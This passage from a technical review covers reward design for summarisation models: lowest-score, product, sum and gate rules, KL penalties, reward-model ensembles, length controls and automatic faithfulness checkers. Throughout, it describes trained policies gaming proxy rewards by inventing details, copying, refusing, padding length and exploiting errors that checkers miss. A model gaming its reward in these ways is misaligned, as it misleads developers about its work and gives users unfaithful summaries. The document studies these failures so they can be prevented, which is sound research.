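| Sum | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gate | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

Under the lowest-score rule, the reward equals coverage whether or not the fifth sentence is true, so inventing that sentence doesn't lower the reward. The model could add six invented sentences without losing any reward, although faithfulness would fall to 40%. The product also penalises an invented sentence less than the sum does here, because it multiplies the 20-point loss in faithfulness by a coverage of only 0.4.

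The rules also lead to summaries of different lengths. Take the model from the earlier calculation that could write ten sentences about the Harwick library, with chances of being right that fall from 98% to 30%. If it again starts with the safest sentence and stops when another would lower its expected reward, the results are:

| Rule | Sentences | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 10 | 74% | 74% |
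| Product | 9 | 79% | 71% |
| Sum | 8 | 84% | 67% |
| Gate | 5 | 93% | 46% |

The lowest-score rule produces a summary with equal scores for faithfulness and coverage, but about a quarter of its sentences are invented. Equal scores therefore do not guarantee faithfulness. In this example, only the gate is stricter than the sum, and it reduces coverage by a third.

These calculations test only the rules, not the full methods that use them. The published methods also score other aspects, and most include a KL penalty or some control on length. The rules could also rank differently with different starting scores. For example, if coverage were already higher than faithfulness, the lowest-score rule would penalise an invention.

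### Rewarding the lowest score

Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, tested the lowest-score rule on news articles and US congressional bills. They used a model called UniEval to score each summary from 0 to 1 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance (including only important content). Each summary's reward was the lowest of its four scores, minus a KL penalty.

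They also tried a method that keeps all four scores and changes how the model learns from them. Each score has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that score fastest. When two gradients $g_p$ and $g_q$ point against each other, so that $g_p\cdot g_q<0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_p\leftarrow g_p-\frac{g_p\cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q\rVert^2}\,g_q$$

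Suppose a model has only two parameters, relevance improves in the direction (1, 0), and fluency improves in the direction (−1, 1). The rule changes the relevance gradient to (0.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction still raises relevance but no longer lowers fluency.

The researchers compared both methods with two simpler ones, adding up the rewards and adding up the training losses for the separate rewards. These are the UniEval scores for BART-Large on congressional bills:

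| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Projected gradients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

Training on the sum of rewards nearly halved fluency while raising the other three scores. Ryu and colleagues take this as a sign that plain addition makes strong aspects stronger and weak ones weaker. But the three gains add up to 0.18 and fluency fell by 0.40, so the total fell. A policy that traded fluency for a higher reward would have raised the total, so something else must have gone wrong in training.

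The KL penalty is one possible cause of the collapse in fluency. The sum of four scores can be four times as large as a single score, so a penalty of the same size restrains the policy less. When the researchers summed the losses instead of the scores, each loss had its own KL penalty and fluency didn't collapse. The two balancing methods scored only 0.008 higher on average than summing the losses.

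Three people with experience of government documents then rated summaries of ten bills. The average faithfulness score was 3.81 for the imitation-trained BART model, 4.17 with the lowest-score rule and 4.42 with projected gradients. Scores for salience, conciseness and ease of understanding also rose. However, the average summary length fell from 73 words to 39 with the lowest-score rule and 37 with projected gradients, so part of the gain in faithfulness may come from making fewer claims. The experts did not rate summaries from either of the models trained on sums, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the balancing rules caused the gains.

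On news articles, the lowest-score rule raised BART-Base's UniEval average from 0.867 to 0.885. But its score on QuestEval, which was not part of the reward, fell from 0.594 to 0.555. QuestEval checks whether questions about the summary can be answered from the source and whether questions about the source can be answered from the summary, so the drop could reflect lost content, unsupported content or both.

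### Multiplying the scores

A product favours balance because a low factor reduces the value of all the others. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, apply this idea in hypervolume optimisation (HVO). A hypervolume is the equivalent of an area or volume for any number of dimensions. For summary $i$ in a GRPO group, with a score $s_i^k$ on each aspect $k$, the reward with equal weights is

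$$R_i=\prod_k\min\!\big(0.99,\;s_i^k-\min_j s_j^k+0.1\big)$$

The reward multiplies one factor for each aspect. Each factor is the summary's score on that aspect minus the worst candidate's score, plus 0.1 so that no factor is zero. Factors of 0.3 and 0.3 give a product of 0.09, while factors of 0.5 and 0.1 give only 0.05, although both pairs add up to 0.6.

Because HVO measures margins from the worst candidate, the other summaries in the group affect how much an invention lowers the reward, and so whether a guess is worthwhile. In the five-sentence illustration, if the group contains only the three possible summaries, the break-even probability is 40%, close to the plain product's 44%. Adding a candidate with only half its sentences supported lowers the worst faithfulness score, and the break-even probability drops to 25%. If the added candidate is instead a faithful one-sentence summary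 that covers a single key fact, the break-even probability rises to 73%.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on UniEval's four scores. Summaries tended to become very short when those were the only rewards, so the researchers added a score that rewarded summaries for compressing the source about as much as human-written ones do.

| Source | Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
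|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | None | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 |
| Bills | GRPO with a sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Bills | HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 |
| News | None | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 |
| News | GRPO with a sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 |
| News | HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 |

On bills, the summed reward led to the compensation that these methods are meant to prevent. Fluency rose by 0.092 and consistency with the source fell by 0.020, so the total improved while the summaries became less faithful by UniEval's measure. HVO raised both fluency and consistency. On news articles, the sum didn't lower consistency, so addition doesn't always have this effect.

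However, faithfulness on the bills improved by only 0.010 over the untrained model, and UniEval produced both the rewards and the evaluation scores. UniEval may also favour copying. On news articles, it gave GPT-4 a consistency score of 0.840 and the much older BART-Base, after imitation training, 0.952. A model could raise such a score by staying close to the source's wording, as the question-answering models trained by Pham and colleagues did.

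### Paying for quality only when nothing is invented

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, use a gate. They first trained a checker, based on Qwen3-4B, to mark the passages in a response that its source does not support. The same model compares the response with a reference answer and produces a writing reward $W$ for helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and novelty. The total is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+W & \text{if the checker marks nothing}\\ -h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

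where $h$ is the share of the text that the checker marked. A response with any marked passage loses the whole writing reward, and also the bonus of 1 for a clean response.

This is stricter than the plain gate in the illustration. If $W$ were coverage, the fifth sentence would have to be more than 94% likely to be true, instead of 80%. The ten-sentence Harwick model would stop after three sentences, with 96% faithfulness and 29% coverage.

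The training data included 2,217 summarisation tasks, 1,452 questions with source texts and 3,000 creative-writing prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers compared the gate with training on each of the two rewards alone and on their average. Lower is better for the two hallucination rates, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Training | Summaries with hallucination | Answers with hallucination | Creative writing | General tasks |
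|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination reward | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of both | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Training on creative writing alone more than tripled the hallucination rate in summaries. This fits the general pattern for preference rewards, although the training included no summarisation tasks. Training with HARPO led to a much lower hallucination rate in summaries than training on the average of both rewards, with little loss of creative-writing quality.

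HARPO's results are not due to the gate alone, because HARPO also changes the mix of tasks during training, from 95% creative writing at the start to 5% at the end. When the researchers kept the gate but used a constant mix, the hallucination rate in summaries was 4.09%, slightly higher than with the averaged reward. When they reversed the order, ending with mostly creative writing, the rate was 9.64%, higher than before training. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the order of the tasks clearly mattered a lot.

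### What a gate costs

A gate depends entirely on its checker to detect hallucinations. On a human-labelled test set, HARPO's checker flagged 61% of the summaries that contained a hallucination, so the other 39% would have received the writing reward. Of all the summaries it flagged, 81% did contain one. With a plain gate and a checker that misses 39% of hallucinations, the break-even probability for the fifth sentence falls from 80% to 71%. If the checker always misses a particular kind of hallucination, that kind loses the model no reward, so training does not discourage it.

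The checker can also wrongly flag an accurate summary, which then loses its writing reward. This could train the model to avoid correct statements that the checker tends to flag. The published hallucination rates don't reveal either problem because, as Yu and colleagues warn, the same checker produced them.

Even with a perfect checker, the model would have an incentive to say little, because a gate passes or fails the summary as a whole. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right, a twenty-sentence summary of a long report has only a 36% chance of passing. The model can earn the writing reward more often by leaving out uncertain facts. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the hallucination reward alone, its responses became short and cautious. With the full method, responses grew longer and then levelled off, so the writing reward seems to have partly offset the incentive to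 say little.

The sum, the product and the lowest score all rank the embellished Harwick summary above the thin one, but a plain gate gives the embellished summary zero and the thin one 0.20. The balanced summary comes first under all four rules, but under the gate, a model that can't yet write balanced summaries would learn to write thin ones. Sentence-level credit, as in the method by Pham and colleagues, avoids penalising accurate sentences for one invented detail.

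Liu and colleagues describe a looser gate that allows a few errors. It grants one reward only when another reaches a chosen threshold. In their mathematics experiments, this protected the more important aim better than giving it a larger weight did. They explain that a model often learns to earn an easy reward first, whatever its weight, and that a threshold withholds this reward until the model scores well enough on the harder one.

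The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of weight did. If a summary received the coverage reward whenever at least 80% of its sentences were supported, the four-sentence summary could add an invented sentence and still qualify, so a fifth sentence would be worth trying however unlikely it was to be true. With a threshold of 90%, the summary would lose the whole coverage reward if one of its five sentences were invented, as it would under the strict gate.

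### Training on conflicting preferences

DPO has no explicit reward to gate or multiply, but it can use separate preferences for each aspect. In a pair of summaries, one might be better on quality and the other on faithfulness. Each set of preferences has its own loss and gradient, and the usual method adds the gradients using weights the developer chooses.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that looks for a better direction close to that weighted sum. It corrects the combined gradient $g_0=w_1g_1+w_2g_2$ in favour of the aspect that would otherwise improve least, and a constant limits the size of the correction. The original version of this correction, from earlier work on multi-task learning, sometimes favoured conciseness too much when quality was weighted at 0.8 and conciseness at 0.2. RACO prevents this by capping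 each aspect's share of the correction at its chosen weight.

The researchers tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. They took the winner on quality from human preferences and counted the shorter summary as the winner on conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the winner on quality was the longer summary. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two rival methods all raised the probability that Llama 3.1 assigns to the better summary relative to the worse one, but only RACO also raised the probability of the shorter summary relative to the longer one. These results do not measure the quality of summaries that the model writes itself.

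A second experiment paired quality with faithfulness, because a summary can read better when it adds inferences missing from the source. Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 summarised 2,000 posts, and two judge models scored the summaries. Chen, Li and colleagues report that RACO achieved better combinations of the two scores than competing methods, particularly when one aspect had most of the weight. This is more direct evidence on faithfulness than the conciseness experiment, but it depends on how well the judge models can distinguish faithfulness from good writing.

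RACO also lets a gain in one aspect offset a loss in another. The researchers prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to points where no small change would improve every aspect at once. These points are also stationary for the ordinary weighted loss, meaning no small change would noticeably lower it. RACO can reach a better point by a better route, but the weights still determine which trade-offs are acceptable, and giving faithfulness a weight of 0.2 does not set a minimum level for it.

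### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

A constraint does set a minimum. A developer could train a summariser to maximise coverage $C$ while keeping average faithfulness $F$ at 95% or more:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[F]\ge 0.95$$

Training usually turns the constraint into a weight that adjusts automatically, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight on faithfulness rises while average faithfulness is below 95% and falls once the model meets the target. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, which is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a general form with one main objective and a minimum for each of the others.

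A constraint can also keep a model from raising an unreliable score too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses such a method as a baseline. The researchers first train policies to maximise a reward model and compare the results with a more trusted model, to find the score beyond which a higher reward no longer means better output. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying close to its starting model. The multiplier on the reward can be negative, so training can lower the score if it overshoots. In summarisation, a developer could use this method to stop rewarding coverage once further gains come from invented details, but would need a trusted measure of faithfulness to find that point.

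Most such constraints apply to averages, which is their weakness. Safe RLHF, a method for making chatbots helpful without being harmful, limits the average harm over all prompts and responses, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. Similarly, a summariser would meet a 95% target for faithfulness if 19 out of 20 summaries were perfect and the other was entirely made up. Inventions concentrated in one kind of source, such as long medical records, could go unnoticed in the average.

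Training with a Lagrange multiplier may not keep even the average cost steady. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the usual guarantees apply to an average over the policies produced during training, and averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is above its limit. This removes the changing multiplier, but the limit still applies to the average response. Other methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of costs. For a summariser, any of these constraints would still depend on a faithfulness score, so invented claims that the checker misses would not count towards the limit.

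## Do KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and length controls prevent the hacking?

Some defences are meant to limit the damage from a faulty score without identifying its errors. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, an ensemble replaces one reward model with several, and a length control removes the reward for writing more. None is specific to summarisation, and much of the evidence comes from chatbots and question answering.

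### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty depends on how likely the starting model was to write a summary, not on whether the summary is accurate. Suppose the starting model adds an invented detail to one summary in five. A policy that always adds one can have a KL divergence as low as log 5, or 1.6. A policy that writes only gibberish that the starting model would produce once in a billion attempts has a divergence of at least 20.7. The penalty is therefore much larger for gibberish than for plausible inventions. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of about 18, more than ten times the minimum for always adding an invented detail.

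A KL penalty can also preserve the starting model's faults. On XSum, where the imitation-trained model often invented details, Roit and colleagues made summaries more faithful by weakening the penalty. In Pham and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy from copying more, but the policy refused more questions instead.

### The over-optimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had seen quality rise and then fall as policies moved away from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a formula to this pattern. To avoid paying for human labels, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence,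 the gold score after reinforcement learning was approximately

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ were three times $\beta$, for example, the peak would come at a KL divergence of about 55, and by about 403 the policy would be no better than its starting model. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so the policy could move further before quality fell.

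Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, but no higher gold scores. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A divergence that is safe for one training method may be unsafe for another. Picking the best of 60,000 responses produces a divergence of only about 10, yet it selects very strongly for responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for the same amount of optimisation.

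The same rise and fall occurs in summarisation without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the posts' own. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the penalty weakened. Under weak penalties, the models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the two summaries in a pair.

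A developer would have trouble finding the peak from training statistics alone. Among models of the same size, a model's accuracy at ranking two summaries did not predict the quality of the summaries it wrote.

### How large should the KL budget be?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of divergence to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

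$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit, but it does give the policy more room to exploit errors.

For the 64,832 Reddit comparisons, the logarithm is at most 11.8. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 14.1 and would increase the limit on the gain by only 9%. This is a rough guide, because real summaries may not fit the assumptions.

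The researchers tested the formula on chat prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the proxies. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They optimised by picking the best of several responses or by reweighting the policy's probabilities, so the test doesn't show whether the same budget suits PPO or GRPO.

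### When a small divergence buys a large false reward

A KL budget offers little protection if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

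Suppose, for example, that the probability that the starting model's summary scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Summaries that score above 1,000 are then one in a million, and their average score is 2,000. Now suppose a policy writes summaries from this group 1% of the time, in the same proportions as the starting model, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 20, at a divergence of 0.08. If it instead writes a summary that scores above 100,000 once in every 10,000 attempts, those summaries average 200,000, so the average reward again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.001. Nearly all its summaries are the same as before, so the higher reward brings no real improvement.

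Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

The researchers found that the scores the reward model Starling 7B gave to LLM-written text looked light-tailed. So did the scores from a smaller reward model, but they tested that one only on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling 7B would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.03 in reward, so this was a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model.

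The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality is the less realistic one. If the model overrates long summaries, its errors depend on length. Coverage also depends on length, so the errors are not independent of coverage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores eventually fell, which independent, normally distributed errors alone could not have caused.

Rare, enormous reward errors are probably not the main danger in summarisation. A modest error is enough for hacking if the policy can produce it in every summary. Scores such as coverage and the share of supported sentences can't exceed 100%, so they can't have a heavy upper tail. Pham and colleagues used a share of this kind as their reward, and their policies still raised it by copying and refusing.

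### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble might catch errors that only some reward models make. Suppose five reward models score a summary of the Harwick item that mentions the invented café. Four give it 0 and one gives it 5. The mean is 1, the median is 0, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1, so using either of the last two removes the benefit of the invention. But if all five models give it 1, all three methods give 1, because the scores don't differ.

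Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different ensemble members need to be. They pretrained T5 models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model, and members of a pretraining ensemble each start from a different one. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, summarising XSum articles with an entailment reward, and dialogue.

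On held-out Reddit comparisons, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 64 candidate summaries, they gave the highest score to the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not.

In the next test, each reward model or ensemble chose the best of 64 candidate summaries. The ensembles average their members' scores. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the imitation-trained policy.

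| Parameters per reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Both kinds of ensemble helped, but ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds helped more. However, a single reward model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as five such models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total). A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain as much from one larger reward model as from an ensemble.

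Reinforcement learning optimises the reward more strongly. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries after training with different KL penalties, ordered from strongest (left) to weakest (right).

| Reward used in training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 220 million | −0.97 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 220 million | −0.96 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
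| Five pretraining seeds, 220 million | −0.96 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One, 770 million | −0.79 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 770 million | −0.79 | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 770 million | −0.79 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| One, 3 billion | −0.74 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 3 billion | −0.71 | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 3 billion | −0.74 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

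With a single small reward model, quality collapsed under the weakest KL penalty. An ensemble of small models with different pretraining seeds reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. At 770 million parameters, this pretraining ensemble was the only option that kept improving as the penalty weakened. At 3 billion, the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally under the weakest penalty, though the pretraining ensemble did better with the median instead of the mean (2.43 against 2.21).

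The best KL penalty weight depends on the reward model. A weight of 0.1 was best for the single small model, but for the largest single model it scored less than half as high as a weight of 0.01.

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, so it may share their errors. To check for this, Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2, an LLM not trained on those comparisons, judge the results obtained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements showed more cases in which summaries got worse as the policy moved further from its starting model, so the larger reward model had not detected some of the damage.

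### Errors that all the reward models shared

On XSum, where the reward was for faithfulness alone, ensembles brought only small gains, and the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a policy could score well on all the reward models simply by writing short summaries. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers with each individual reward model and with the ensemble. This resembles the loss of detail that Roit and colleagues observed with a single entailment classifier.

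On the Reddit posts, training against an ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the text they shared with the post. The summaries labellers preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied only slightly more, but training greatly exaggerated both tendencies. In dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data contained lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the model's responses did.

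An ensemble can signal uncertainty only when its members disagree. They disagree about hard cases when summaries resemble the training data, but once the policy writes summaries unlike any in the data, they may all extrapolate in the same way. Training the members with different random seeds also doesn't remove a bias in the preference comparisons. If labellers tend to miss made-up claims that are worded confidently, every reward model in the ensemble learns from the same mistakes.

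### How much of a reward gain is length?

Length explained about a third of the lead that Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy had over imitation training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a larger effect in some other tasks. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on general questions answered from the web, technical questions and dialogue, but not on summaries. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into groups spanning 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group, where a gain can't come from a large change in length.

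They also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

$$R=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target. The win rates below are against the imitation-trained model, with a set of LLM judges.

| Task | Tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
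| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few responses to web questions had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%.

A reward for length alone did about as well as the learned reward in all three tasks. The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On web questions, picking the longest of eight responses from the model before reinforcement learning gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, whereas training with the length reward gave 118 tokens and 56%. Without a KL penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53% on web questions and 51% on dialogue. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length with useful description.

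### Taking length out of the reward

A developer can subtract a penalty for length, as several of the weighted sums do, but this doesn't always work with a learned reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried it, training didn't raise the reward on either question-answering task. In dialogue, the responses became shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. Tripling the KL penalty nearly halved the length of answers to web questions but hardly changed it in the other two tasks, and judges preferred ordinary PPO in all three.

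Balancing the comparisons so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On technical questions, the policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and beat those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On web questions, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. In dialogue, most of the correlation remained.

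*ODIN* (2024), a method from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two output layers, one for a quality score $r^Q$ and one for a length score $r^L$. Their sum must predict which response people preferred, while an extra loss pushes the two scores apart:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,\text{length})\big|-\rho(r^L,\text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of examples. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score correlates perfectly with length. Another term keeps the two output layers from relying on the same features. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

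The researchers tested ODIN on chat with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. The correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar lengths, GPT-4 and eight student raters preferred responses from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

ODIN's reward model was still biased towards longer responses, despite the near-zero correlation with length. It matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model matched 39.3% of the preferences for shorter responses.

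Controlling for length could remove some of the reward for coverage, because adding an important fact usually makes a summary longer. It also doesn't separate facts from inventions. For example, "The repairs will cost £220,000" and "The library gains a café" have the same number of words.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction for DPO on summaries, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Win rates still rose and then fell, and the corrected version did worse than ordinary DPO under a strong KL penalty. Length was only one of the features the model could exploit, and they conclude that the correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

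### Collecting new labels during training

A developer can also pause training, have people compare the policy's latest summaries, retrain the reward model and continue. If the policy has started adding "an attempted compromise" to every Reddit summary, labellers can reject it.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If distances add up and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold score is

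$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from relabelling. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\beta d$, but each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of rounds again. The assumptions are optimistic because they imply that doubling the number of rounds doubles the highest score a policy can reach, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction by relabelling, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

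The logarithmic limit of Aouad and colleagues does not rule out a larger benefit from relabelling, because it assumes that pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards, whereas relabelling concentrates on summaries that the current reward model favours.

Labels are expensive, though. A round of labelling as large as the Reddit dataset would cost about £19,000 in wages at the 30 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid. Smaller rounds are cheaper, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Later rounds can reuse earlier labels, so they may need fewer new ones.

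More rounds also don't help with errors that labellers keep missing. Gao and colleagues' gold model was correct by definition, but human labellers often miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues found. A reward model retrained on their labels can learn to reject a strange formula and still reward an invented café. To prevent this, labellers would have to check each claim against the source, which would take longer and make every round more expensive.

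## How can a real improvement be told from a hacked score?

Labelling every summary by hand is expensive, so most studies of these rewards use an automatic checker to show that training worked. In some, including the one that introduced HARPO, the same checker also supplied the reward. Training then encourages whatever the checker wrongly accepts, so the checker's scores can't reveal those mistakes.

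Suppose the source supports a share $P$ of a model's sentences. If a checker accepts a share $t$ of the supported sentences and a share $f$ of the unsupported ones, the model's score is

$$S=tP+f(1-P)$$

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial checkers that each accept about 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones. At those rates, a model scores 83% when 90% of its claims are supported. Suppose training steers the model towards errors that the checker misses, so that the checker accepts 90% of unsupported claims. The score then rises to 89%, even if the share of supported claims falls to 80%.

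*Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that automatic metrics misestimate the accuracy of different systems by inconsistent amounts, so comparisons based on them can mislead, and a developer can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant. Under Roit and colleagues' entailment reward, the classifier accepted 94.7% of summaries, but human raters accepted only 56.6%.

### How accurate are current checkers?

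LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which breaks claims into parts and combines the answers of three models, averages 79.5% balanced accuracy across the datasets. The best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026, nimble-v4-max, matched it. Both do worse on most kinds of summary than on RAGTruth, which mixes summaries with other text written from supplied sources.

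| Text checked | GauntletScore | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN) | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Interview summaries | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Meeting summaries | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| RAGTruth | 87.8% | 90.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its prediction for every claim.

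Accuracy on benchmarks that look easier needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two older sets of news summaries. On SummEval, the models matched 88.7% and 86.9% of the human labels. But only 18.4% of those summaries count as hallucinated, so a checker that never reported a hallucination would score 81.6%. The models' scores of 86.0% and 87.7% on the other set are more impressive, because about half of its summaries contain errors.

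Some of the models' apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. When both models disagreed with the original label, two adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. The adjudicators were members of the research team and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found wrong and ambiguous labels, including in LLM-AggreFact's two news datasets.

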